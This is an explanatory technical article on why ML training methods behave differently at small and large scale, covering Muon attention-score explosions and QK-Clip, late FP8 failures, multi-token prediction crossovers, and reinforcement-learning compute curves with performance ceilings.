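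### Why attention scores can grow until training fails

Large models can also become unstable in their attention sublayers. Each sublayer contains several attention heads, which look for different relationships between tokens. For every token, a head multiplies the token's vector x by one learned matrix to get a query q and by another to get a key k. The score between tokens i and j is

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

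where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head combines information from the tokens according to these weights.

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, they get weights of 73% and 27%. If both learned matrices become ten times as large, the scores become 200 and 100, and the second token's weight falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The head's output then effectively depends on only one token. Small changes to the scores barely affect that output, so the gradient provides almost no information about how to correct them.

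Normalization limits the size of x, so very high scores usually mean that the query and key matrices have grown. The score depends on both, so their growth compounds. Researchers had seen this problem well before Muon, for example in a 22-billion-parameter vision model, and solved it with QK-norm, which rescales every query and key before calculating the score.

#### Muon in larger models

The developers of Kimi K2 had first used Muon in Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. One of them, 苏剑林 (Jianlin Su, 2025), reports in the post *QK-Clip* that the highest attention score in that model rose to about 120 and then fell without intervention. Weight decay seems enough to control the scores in smaller models.

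It was not enough in a larger model. In *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team (2025) trained a model with 53 billion parameters (9 billion active per token) using plain Muon, and its highest attention score passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps. Scores that high usually lead to loss spikes and sometimes make training fail.

The team hypothesizes that the scores explode because Muon's updates to a matrix are equally strong in all directions, while AdamW's are strong in a few and weak in the rest. A Muon update is therefore more likely to line up with a direction in which the matrix is already strong and strengthen it further. Such alignment should still be rare, which fits the finding that only a few heads had exploding scores. Weights trained with Muon were also more evenly spread across directions in Moonlight, as the hypothesis predicts.

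Attention scores can also explode with other optimizers. 苏剑林 found exploding scores in DeepSeek-V3, whose developers used AdamW, and notes that Google limited the scores in Gemma 2, also trained with an Adam-type optimizer. The risk also depends on weight decay, which restrains the scores. Qiu and colleagues' rule for transferring Muon's settings reduces weight decay as models become wider, so it might weaken this restraint in the models that need it most.

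#### Clipping the query and key matrices

Several obvious remedies failed. Stronger weight decay made the model noticeably worse, and lower learning rates for the query and key matrices did not stop the growth. Capping the scores before softmax still let the underlying query-key products grow. QK-norm works, but it needs the full keys, which are not available when Kimi K2 generates text because its attention stores a compressed version to save memory. A partial version of QK-norm controlled the scores but made the model very bad at handling long texts.

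The method that worked, QK-Clip, rescales the query and key matrices directly. After every training step, it checks the highest score S in each head. If S is above a threshold of 100, it multiplies that head's query and key matrices by √(100/S). For example, a head with a top score of 400 has both matrices halved, which brings the score down to 100. In Kimi K2's form of attention, all heads share some components, so the actual rule leaves those unchanged and multiplies the matching query component by the full 100/S. An early version shrank every head in a layer whenever one exceeded the threshold, which needlessly weakened heads that were below it.

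In Kimi K2's training run, attention scores first reached the clipping threshold of 100 after about 7,000 of 220,000 steps, or roughly 500 billion tokens. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the attention heads needed clipping at least once. After that, all scores stayed below 100 without clipping. The run covered 15.5 trillion tokens and had no loss spikes.

Clipping does not seem to harm the model. In a 3-billion-parameter model, a much stricter threshold of 30 barely changed the loss or test scores. The evidence that Kimi K2 needed clipping is less direct, because there is no run of the same size without it. Attention scores grew in the 53-billion-parameter experiment, but finding out how often such growth ends in failure would require comparing runs with and without clipping.

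High attention scores can be harmless. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model, has scores of about 4,800 in heads that give most of their attention to a particular token. During fine-tuning with either AdamW or Muon, the highest score in the model changed by at most 1%, although scores in some of these heads grew by as much as 13–20%. Steady growth in scores is therefore a better warning sign than any fixed threshold.

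### Low-precision training that fails late

Training in low precision saves time and memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. For a long time, most developers used 16-bit formats. Newer chips can do arithmetic about twice as fast in FP8, an 8-bit format, but FP8 covers a much narrower range. One common version cannot represent anything above 448. The computer therefore multiplies each group of numbers by a scale factor that makes the largest one fit. A single outlier can push the rest of the group toward zero, and an unexpected outlier can exceed the range.

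Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in FP8 and found that training became unstable only after about 200 billion tokens. Earlier FP8 experiments had used at most about 100 billion tokens, too few to reveal the problem.

The cause was SwiGLU, a function in the feedforward sublayers that multiplies two learned projections of the same input. Over a long run, the weights of some pairs of projections aligned. Their product then grew roughly with the square of the input, which produced outliers too large for FP8. Fishman and colleagues fixed this by scaling each channel by its own factor before the conversion to 8 bits and reversing the scaling afterward. With this change, FP8 training matched 16-bit results and was up to 34% faster.

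FP8 has since worked at much larger scale. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, mostly in FP8 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using separate scale factors for small blocks of numbers. DeepSeek had first compared FP8 with 16-bit training on two smaller models for about a trillion tokens each, long enough to expose a failure like the one Fishman and colleagues found. In 2025, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in a 4-bit format, keeping some sensitive layers in higher precision, and got results close to those of an 8-bit run.

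Outliers remain a concern even in 16-bit training. Zhang and colleagues used a 16-bit format for the stress test in which a feedforward sublayer produced enormous values. They suggest that such values may be why DeepSeek-V4 limits the output of SwiGLU.

### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

Small models can still reveal some instabilities if they are trained at learning rates far above normal. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used this method to reproduce two problems that other researchers had reported only in large models.

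The first instability was the growth of attention scores. Without QK-norm, training failed above a certain learning rate, and that threshold was lower for larger models. A large model at a normal learning rate can therefore fail for the same reason as a small model at a very high one. QK-norm, which had worked in large models, also worked in small ones. With it, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3.

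The second problem was drift in the scores that a model assigns to every possible next token. Adding the same number to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the usual loss does not stop them from drifting together. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters, the scores became extremely negative near the end of training. A small penalty on this drift, which developers had already used in large models, prevented the failure. Weight decay also prevented it in the larger models tested.

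Wortsman and colleagues trained each model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. They measured its sensitivity to the learning rate as the average gap between the final loss and the best result, capping the loss of a failed run at that of an untrained model. Even with QK-norm, larger models were more sensitive, and adding layers increased sensitivity faster than adding width. A longer warmup reduced sensitivity. μP, the theory that Qiu and colleagues used to set learning rates, kept the best learning rate steady as models grew but did not make them less sensitive or remove the need for QK-norm at high rates.

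#### Predicting a failure in advance

Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a failure. They recorded the highest attention score after 2,000 steps in models of several sizes and fitted a curve for each learning rate. Every run with a score above 10,000 had failed, and the curve for a learning rate of 0.01 implied that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that score. They trained the model, and it failed with a score close to the predicted value.

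A similar trend revealed a poorly documented problem. Gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, until they were about as small as ε, the constant AdamW adds to avoid dividing by zero. At that point, ε makes the updates too small. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3. In smaller models, the usual value had little effect, so comparing their final losses would not have shown that it needed to change.

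### Which failures a stress test would catch

A stress test of this kind would probably have caught the growth of attention scores in Kimi's models, since Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the same failure in much smaller models. But they used AdamW, so their results do not show how high Muon's learning rate would have to be to trigger it. Tracking the highest attention score across several model sizes would also help, although the trend may be hard to see at first. The score peaked at a harmless 120 in Moonlight and then fell, but it passed 1,000 in a model only about three times as large.

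The instability of Hyper-Connections would be harder to catch in a shallow model. A higher learning rate may make the mixing matrices amplify the signal more, but the gain compounds over only 24 sublayers. A narrow model with many layers would be a better test. With vectors of length 512, a 60-layer model has only about 190 million parameters outside the embedding and output layer, and training it at the Chinchilla ratio takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A researcher could also calculate the combined gain of the mixing matrices directly. If it is 5 after 24 sublayers, the average is 1.07 per sublayer, and the gain over 120 sublayers would be about 3,400 if the matrices behave the same way in the deeper model.

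Neither test would guarantee a correct prediction. The 7-billion-parameter model with Hyper-Connections was as deep as DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter model and remained stable, so a narrow, deep model might also remain stable. Zhang and colleagues exposed a weakness in mHC by combining many layers with a high learning rate, but only in a 230-billion-parameter model. It is not known whether the same weakness would appear in a narrow model with 64 layers.

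A test that only raises the learning rate would probably miss the late failure of FP8 training. Wortsman and colleagues trained in a 16-bit format on about 13 billion tokens per model, so their experiments could not have shown it. They also focused on runs that fail gradually, not on sudden loss spikes, which can have other causes. A useful proxy would have to use the same 8-bit arithmetic as the large run and last for hundreds of billions of tokens. Training a model with 150 million parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/47 of the compute the 7-billion-parameter model used to reach the same point. But a small model's weights might align at a different rate, so researchers would also need to monitor the largest values in the feedforward sublayers.

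Stress tests can also lead developers to reject good ideas. A method that fails at ten times the normal learning rate may work well at the rate a developer would choose, and Wortsman and colleagues note that sensitivity to the learning rate matters little if the best rate is already known. When a method fails a stress test, it is therefore better to look for the cause before rejecting it. For example, a developer who had dropped Muon when attention scores exploded would have given up its speedup because of a problem that affected about one attention head in eight and that a simple rule could control.

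## Multi-token prediction, which hurts small models and helps large ones

Some methods, such as multi-token prediction, hurt small models and help only large ones. Multi-token prediction trains a language model to predict several upcoming tokens at once. In a 2024 study of models trained on code, it lowered scores for models with up to 600 million parameters and raised them for models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion. A developer who tested it only on small models would have dropped it, but DeepSeek, NVIDIA and others now use it in very large models.

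Multi-token prediction is usually thought to hurt small models because they have no capacity to spare for the extra task. Most of the evidence fits this explanation, but the gains in large models are much clearer on code than on ordinary text.

### How multi-token prediction works

In ordinary training, the loss after the tokens x₁ to x_t depends only on the probability of the next one, x_(t+1). Multi-token prediction adds the losses for the n tokens that follow:

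L_n = −Σ_t Σ_i log P(x_(t+i) | x₁, …, x_t), with i running from 1 to n

With n = 4, the model predicts the next token and the three after it without seeing the tokens in between.

In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) used a shared trunk of Transformer layers that produces one vector per position. Each of n single-layer output heads uses that vector to predict the token a different distance ahead. They removed one trunk layer for every extra head, so the models they compared had the same number of parameters.

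After training, a developer can discard the extra heads and use the model as usual, or keep them to speed up generation. The extra heads draft several tokens, which the main head checks in a single pass. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model generated code three times as fast.

Gloeckle and colleagues speculate that the extra losses improve the model by giving more weight to important choices. Suppose one token determines how a program continues, and the tokens after it are easy to predict only once that token is known. With n = 4, the choice affects 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 terms of the loss, while a token without consequences affects only 4.

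### Results at six model sizes

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on code, using 91 billion tokens for the four smaller sizes and 210 billion for the two larger ones. They tested the models on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short programming problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 100 attempts. In each cell, the first number is for next-token training and the second for four-token training.

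| Parameters | MBPP, 1 attempt | MBPP, 100 attempts | HumanEval, 1 attempt | HumanEval, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 → 1.0 | 29.9 → 20.1 | 1.9 → 1.2 | 10.9 → 8.6 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 → 3.0 | 45.2 → 38.0 | 2.9 → 2.7 | 16.7 → 15.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 → 7.4 | 51.0 → 50.1 | 4.6 → 4.8 | 24.3 → 22.5 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 → 12.7 | 60.4 → 61.1 | 7.2 → 7.2 | 29.8 → 33.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 → 26.0 | 74.7 → 76.0 | 12.8 → 13.8 | 51.7 → 58.5 |
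| 13 billion | 26.0 → 30.5 | 77.0 → 79.2 | 14.1 → 15.8 | 56.0 → 63.5 |

Multi-token prediction starts to help between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters for single attempts, and between 1.3 and 3 billion for 100 attempts. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 70 times as much as a 10¹⁹ FLOP proxy run. Gloeckle and colleagues think the need for scale is a likely reason researchers had largely overlooked the method.

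### A rejection at 1 billion parameters

*KORMo* (2025) describes a 10.8-billion-parameter Korean-English model whose developers used a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy to choose its design. After 60 billion tokens of English web text, the proxy averaged 43.38 on nine scores with next-token training and 41.35 with DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction. The developers suspected that the proxy had too little capacity and too little data for multi-token prediction. They still chose next-token training for the full model, although Gloeckle and colleagues had found that multi-token prediction improved results on code at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters.

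Large gains and losses on individual benchmarks partly cancel out in the average. Multi-token prediction lowered the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 65.2 to 49.1, but raised one of the scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, from 32.8 to 41.7.

### Use in large models

DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, used multi-token prediction, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers kept the method unchanged. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) also lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with it.

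This does not prove that the method makes large models better, because developers also want faster generation. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives both model quality and faster generation as reasons for using it, while *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the extra head as a way to draft tokens.

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) makes a direct comparison in a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters, trained on 105 billion tokens. Predicting one extra token significantly improved test scores and added 7% to training time, but hardly changed the next-token validation loss. A researcher who judged the method by loss, as is usual in proxy runs, would have missed the benefit even at that size.

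### Larger vocabularies

A larger vocabulary can also help a large model and harm a small one. In *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings that used a three-character alphabet and followed an artificial grammar. One tokenizer treated each character as a token, and the other grouped characters in threes, which gave 27 possible tokens. With the 3-gram tokenizer, a model with 85 million parameters generated grammatical strings more often, but one with 2.4 million parameters did so less often.

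To find the cause, Huang and colleagues changed the input and output separately. Using 3-gram tokens as input helped both the smaller and the larger model. Training the models to predict 3-gram tokens, and keeping only the first character of each prediction, helped the larger model but harmed the smaller one. The harm therefore came from the harder prediction task, which closely resembles multi-token prediction.

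The distinction also matters for real text. When Huang and colleagues added 12.8 million entries for short token sequences to the input vocabulary, a 400-million-parameter model matched the loss of an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model. These parameter counts exclude the added entries, which take up memory but almost no compute. A researcher who tested only a larger tokenizer for both input and output might have missed this gain, because the larger output vocabulary could harm a small model enough to cancel it.

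### Why capacity might matter

All the output heads share one vector per position, which has 1,024 numbers in Gloeckle and colleagues' smallest model and 5,120 in their largest. That vector has to hold the information for predicting the fourth token ahead as well as the next one. A small model still makes many avoidable errors on the next token, so anything it gives up to look further ahead significantly hurts its performance. A large model has more room, and what it learns about where a passage is going may also help it predict the next token.

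If this is right, a less demanding extra task should do less harm. In Gloeckle and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicting two tokens changed every score by at most half a point, while predicting four lowered one score by more than seven points.

Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, found a similar difference between tokens and bytes. They trained models on about 1.7 billion tokens of mixed text and measured how well the main head predicted new text, in bits per byte (lower is better):

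| Parameters | Next token | Four tokens | Next byte | Four bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| 3 billion | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.08 |

A token in their data averaged about 3.5 bytes, so predicting four bytes means looking only slightly more than one token ahead. They also tried starting with four predictions and dropping the extra ones during training. The byte models then did better than those trained only to predict the next byte, but the token models still did worse than those trained only to predict the next token.

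Larger models are also better at the extra task before any training on it. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) used the probabilities of ordinary next-token models to predict a token beyond the next one, and the predictions improved with model size.

But a small model can benefit if the task is simple enough. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models on children's stories and tested whether they could complete a two-token name that had already appeared in the story. Two-token prediction greatly improved this ability in models with up to 30 million parameters (not counting embeddings), but the advantage disappeared at 100 million. Testing a series of sizes on this task alone would have suggested that the method helps only small models. The benefit seems to depend on a model's capacity relative to the difficulty of the text, so no single parameter count marks the point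 where the method starts to work.

### Other explanations for the crossover

Random noise is unlikely to explain the results on code, because they improved in such an orderly way as the models grew. Gloeckle and colleagues reported six scores at each size, for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on both tests. Four-token training lowered all six at 0.3 and 0.6 billion parameters. At 1.3 billion it raised three and lowered three, at 3 billion it raised five and left one unchanged, and at the two largest sizes it raised all six. However, the scores overlap, and the published error bars cover only the choice of test problems, not variation between training runs.

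The amount of data also cannot explain the change of sign, because it occurred among the four models trained on 91 billion tokens. However, the smallest of these was trained on about 300 tokens per parameter and the largest on only 30, and long training may weaken the method. On a set of school math problems, Gloeckle and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model did better with two-token prediction after 200 billion tokens of ordinary text, but worse after 500 billion. Training length relative to model size is not the whole explanation, though, because small models also did worse with multi-token prediction in KORMo's test, with 45 tokens per parameter, and in Aynetdinov and Akbik's, with about one.

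Removing trunk layers might also have hurt the small models more. Four-token training removed 3 of the smallest model's 18 trunk layers and 3 of the largest model's 40. But the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost a slightly larger share of its layers than the 0.6-billion one (3 of 24 against 3 of 27), yet did much better relative to its baseline. Aynetdinov and Akbik also found about the same harm when they added simple heads without removing any layers.

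Untuned settings are harder to rule out as a cause of the crossover. Gloeckle and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 at every size, probably too low for the smallest models. They also weighted the losses for all the predicted tokens equally. Since Adam-type optimizers largely cancel the gradient's overall size, adding three losses leaves the next-token loss with a smaller share of each update. In a small model with a low learning rate, this could slow learning of next-token prediction. Tuning the learning rate and the weight of the extra losses at every size would show how much of the crossover remains.

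Gentler settings seem to limit the harm. Huang and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion parameters, 260 million of them active, to predict one extra token, and gave that prediction's loss a weight of 0.1. The next-token loss rose from 2.554 to 2.556 with Gloeckle and colleagues' heads and to 2.555 with DeepSeek's, and test scores barely changed with either. KORMo's 16-point drop on ARC-Easy is much larger, so the training settings may have contributed as much as the model's size.

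#### Weaker results on ordinary text

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, found no sign that the method improves with scale on general tests. They trained models on educational web text, with four-token prediction in the multi-token versions:

| Parameters | Tests (of nine) on which four-token training led | HellaSwag, next-token → four-token |
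|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 4 | 42.5 → 42.7 |
| 1.8 billion | 4 | 60.1 → 58.3 |
| 7 billion | 2 | 67.4 → 65.9 |

Their two 7-billion-parameter models were about equal at programming even after further training on code. Gloeckle and colleagues had also found that multi-token prediction did not raise scores on multiple-choice tests at 7 billion parameters, and that predicting four tokens lowered them slightly, though the method did improve summaries. On ordinary text, the method may therefore start to help only above 7 billion parameters, or it may never help on some tasks.

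One possible reason is that code is easier to predict several tokens ahead. When Gloeckle and colleagues' four-token models drafted text, they averaged 3.5 tokens per pass on code and 3.1 on Wikipedia text. Zuhri and colleagues also think exact prediction is too hard. They replaced it with an easier task, ranking tokens by how soon they will appear, which improved most scores at all three model sizes. A developer whose small test of multi-token prediction fails could try an easier version before giving up.

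#### Noise that grows with scale

Teoh offers an explanation that conflicts with the capacity account. Let p be the probabilities that an extra head assigns to a future token, q the probabilities that the main head assigns to the same token once it has the intervening text, and x the actual outcome (1 for the token that appeared, 0 for all others). The error that drives training can be split into two parts:

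p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

The first part pulls the extra head toward the model's own better-informed prediction. The second depends on which token happened to appear, so it contains noise that scaling does not remove. In models of 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, Teoh found that this noise interfered more with learning as models grew. Removing the second part from the extra heads' training signal improved next-token prediction at every size.

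On this account, multi-token prediction should hurt larger models more than small ones. But both effects could operate at once, and Teoh's largest model is smaller than the models in which Gloeckle and colleagues found clear gains. *AdaMTP* (2026) gives some evidence of interference in a larger model. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on school math problems was 11.3% with next-token training, 11.6% with two heads and 9.7% with six, so even a larger model evidently does not benefit from every additional head.

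### Instruction tuning and a threshold that moved

In 2021, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google found a similar crossover in instruction tuning, which further trains an already trained language model on many tasks phrased as written instructions. Instruction tuning improved performance on unseen kinds of tasks in models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered it in models with 8 billion or fewer. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity.

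A year later, Chung and colleagues, also at Google, used about 1,800 tasks for instruction tuning and included examples with written reasoning. This improved T5-family models with as few as 80 million parameters. The models also differed in type from those in the 2021 study, so the larger collection of tasks may not fully explain the improvement. But small models can clearly benefit from instruction tuning, and the 2021 threshold of somewhere between 8 and 68 billion parameters applied only to that study's recipe and models.

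### What a series of sizes can reveal

The result of a test at one small size is correct for that size, but a larger model may respond differently. At 0.3 billion parameters, a model trained to predict four tokens at once instead of one solved a third fewer MBPP problems within 100 attempts at each, and better tuning might not have reversed that.

Testing a second small size would have hinted that the deficit shrinks as models grow. Between 0.3 and 0.6 billion parameters, the deficit on that score fell from 33% to 16%, and the percentage deficits on the other five scores shrank too. Extending each trend as a straight line on logarithmic axes puts the crossovers between about 0.7 and 5.6 billion parameters, while the actual crossovers were at about 1 to 2 billion.

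The hint is easy to miss, however. Both models were solving more problems, so the deficit in percentage points grew on two of the six scores. A shrinking deficit also does not guarantee a crossover, since the two methods could end up performing equally well.

The best number of tokens to predict at once rose with model size. At 0.3 billion parameters, next-token training scored highest on all six measures. At 1.3 billion, two-token training scored highest on three, and at 3 billion, four-token training scored highest on five. A researcher who tested only four-token training at the smaller sizes would have missed this trend.

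Confirming the gain still requires testing a model above the crossover size on tasks where it has to write code. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 91 billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is far more than a typical proxy run but only 1/60,000 of a 10²⁶ FLOP frontier run. That is little compute for a large developer to use on retesting an idea whose deficit shrinks as models grow.

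## Reinforcement learning recipes that start fast and level off early

A proxy run can mislead because it is too short, even when it uses the same model as the full run. In reinforcement learning, some training recipes improve a model quickly and then level off, while others start slowly and end higher. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare recipes, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but gave better results in long runs.

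They also proposed a way to forecast the end of a run from its beginning. Their forecasts were accurate, but the runs had already made about 90% of their eventual progress when the forecasts began. Later studies found it much harder to predict from a run's early stages where it will level off.

### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch, and a program checks them and gives each a reward, such as +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The computer then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with above-average rewards for that problem more probable and the others less probable. The updated model answers the next batch, and the cycle repeats. If the answers to a problem are all correct or all wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing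 from that problem.

These runs can take a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours to train its R1-Zero model with reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured progress by the pass rate, the share of answers that are correct, on 1,000 math problems kept out of training. They fitted this curve:

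R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, which they measured in GPU-hours.
- R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, A − R₀.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

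This is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It describes a single model trained for longer on one set of problems, unlike a pretraining scaling law.

Two hypothetical recipes both have R₀ = 0.20 and B = 1. Recipe 1 has a ceiling of 0.50 and a midpoint of 1,000. Recipe 2 has a ceiling of 0.62 and a midpoint of 4,000.

| Compute | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
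| 100 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 6,500 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A developer who stopped both runs at 1,000 would choose recipe 1, which is 7 percentage points ahead. The curves cross at 6,500, and recipe 2 leads by 10 points at 100,000.

The compute-equivalent gain of recipe 2 is 0.39 at a compute of 1,000 and 3.5 at 9,000. From 10,000 on, it has no finite value because recipe 1 can never reach recipe 2's score. Khatri and colleagues warn in their ICLR slides that developers "cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer".

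#### Why the early curve does not reveal the ceiling

When C is far below C_mid, the curve is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

At low compute, a recipe with a high ceiling and a late midpoint can therefore score about the same as one with a low ceiling and an early midpoint. Suppose a third recipe has a ceiling of 0.80 and a midpoint of 2,000. At a compute of 100, it scores 0.229 and recipe 1 scores 0.227, a difference that random variation could easily hide. At 100,000, it scores 0.79 and recipe 1 scores 0.50.

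A run has to go well past the midpoint of its curve to show clearly where it will level off. Near the midpoint, the curve is almost a straight line against the logarithm of compute, with a slope of B(A − R₀)/4. Doubling the eventual gain, A − R₀, and halving B leaves this slope unchanged, so the two cases are hard to tell apart until the curve bends toward its ceiling.

### Which choices raised the ceiling

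Khatri and colleagues first tested most changes one at a time, usually for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Two of the largest improvements changed how the model learns from answers generated by a slightly older version of itself. Such answers occur because, to save time, some GPUs generate answers while others update the model. To account for the difference between versions, the update weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability when it was generated.

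DAPO, a widely used method, compares a token's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that generated it. It stops learning from a token in a good answer once the ratio of the two passes a limit. CISPO uses the ratio as a weight and caps it, but keeps learning from the token. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer. Both had much higher performance ceilings than DAPO, whose ceiling rose as the limit increased and then fell.

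The other improvement was more precise arithmetic. The GPUs that write answers and those that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities, which distorts the ratio. Computing the last layer in 32-bit arithmetic on both sets of GPUs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling, but they slowed early progress. The table gives the fitted values, with the last column calculated from them.

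| Run | Ceiling A | Midpoint C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Share of eventual gain by 4,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of up to 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 70% |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 12% |
| Batch size 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 65% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 15% |

At 4,000 GPU-hours, the two slower runs have barely begun to improve. If all the runs started with a pass rate between 0.2 and 0.4, the fitted curves cross at roughly 27,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours in both comparisons. These crossovers are uncertain because the ceilings differ by only 0.035 to 0.04, and Khatri and colleagues put the error on each ceiling at about 0.02. With small batches, scores on separate tests also stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

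Other choices mainly changed speed. PipelineRL, which immediately sends each model update to the GPUs that generate answers, reached a similar ceiling much sooner than the usual method of alternating between generating answers and training. Three ways of normalizing rewards gave similar results. But the paper is inconsistent about which choices mainly affect speed. Its abstract includes the selection of training problems among them, yet in one experiment the ceiling rose when the researchers dropped problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time. According to an appendix, PipelineRL also affects the ceiling.

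#### The same change can have different effects

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then reversed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were within the 0.02 margin of error, even when they removed 32-bit arithmetic or replaced CISPO with DAPO. Going back to DAPO mainly slowed learning, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77.

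The 32-bit arithmetic probably mattered more in the first experiment because DAPO is especially sensitive to small errors in the ratio. It also helped when the researchers used ScaleRL on a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama-4 Scout. The ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe and the model, so a developer can't measure one component's effect once and assume it will hold for other recipes and models.

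This may explain a disagreement with *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026). That review says that data, the quality of the answer checker and context raise the ceiling, while loss design and precision more directly affect speed. The experiments that started from ScaleRL fit this account, but those that started from the weaker recipe do not.

Data and model size clearly matter too. Scout had a ceiling of 0.710 and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes training a computer-use model on 1,400, 3,000 or 12,000 tasks. More tasks gave a higher ceiling, and the three runs kept the same order throughout training, so a short comparison would have picked the best one.

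### A similar reversal in the number of answers

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, varied how many answers a model writes to each problem before an update. Their experiments used three base models and about 120,000 GPU-hours. Here too, the ranking reversed as runs got longer. Models that wrote few answers per problem improved quickly but leveled off early, while models that wrote many improved for longer and eventually did better.

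The best number of answers per problem rose with compute up to a point. On easier problems, with 32 problems in each batch, it leveled off at 512, and even 2,048 gave no further improvement. It leveled off sooner on hard problems, where many of the extra answers went to problems the model could not yet solve. The best number also depended on the amount of data. With 6,000 training problems, it was 512 at high compute, but with only 500 problems it was 256, and 512 led to overfitting.

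The researchers attribute the benefit of more answers to interference between problems, where an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. After the same amount of compute, models trained with few answers per problem mastered some problems and almost never solved others. Training with more answers per problem spread the improvement more evenly.

Khatri and colleagues found little effect when they varied the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32, but they kept the total batch size constant, so more answers meant fewer problems. In the main experiments of Cheng, Xie and colleagues, more answers also meant larger batches, so part of their result may be the same batch-size effect that Khatri and colleagues measured. But when Cheng, Xie and colleagues fixed the total at 8,192 answers, more answers per problem still worked better in longer runs on easier problems.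 The two studies' results may differ mainly because they covered different ranges.

### How far the forecasts held

Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts by fitting the curve to the first part of a run and then continuing the run. The results closely followed the predictions. The table shows three of these tests, with shares of the eventual gain calculated from the fitted curves.

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Continued to | Share of gain when the fit ended | Share at the end |
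|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard settings | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
| 8 billion parameters, batch size 2,048 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

In the longest run, the curve implies that the pass rate rose by at most 0.03 between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, so predicting no change would have been almost as accurate. The tests support the idea of a ceiling, because a straight line through the later part of the fitted data would have predicted a much larger rise. But they do not show that researchers can find the ceiling of a slow recipe that has made only 12% or 15% of its gain.

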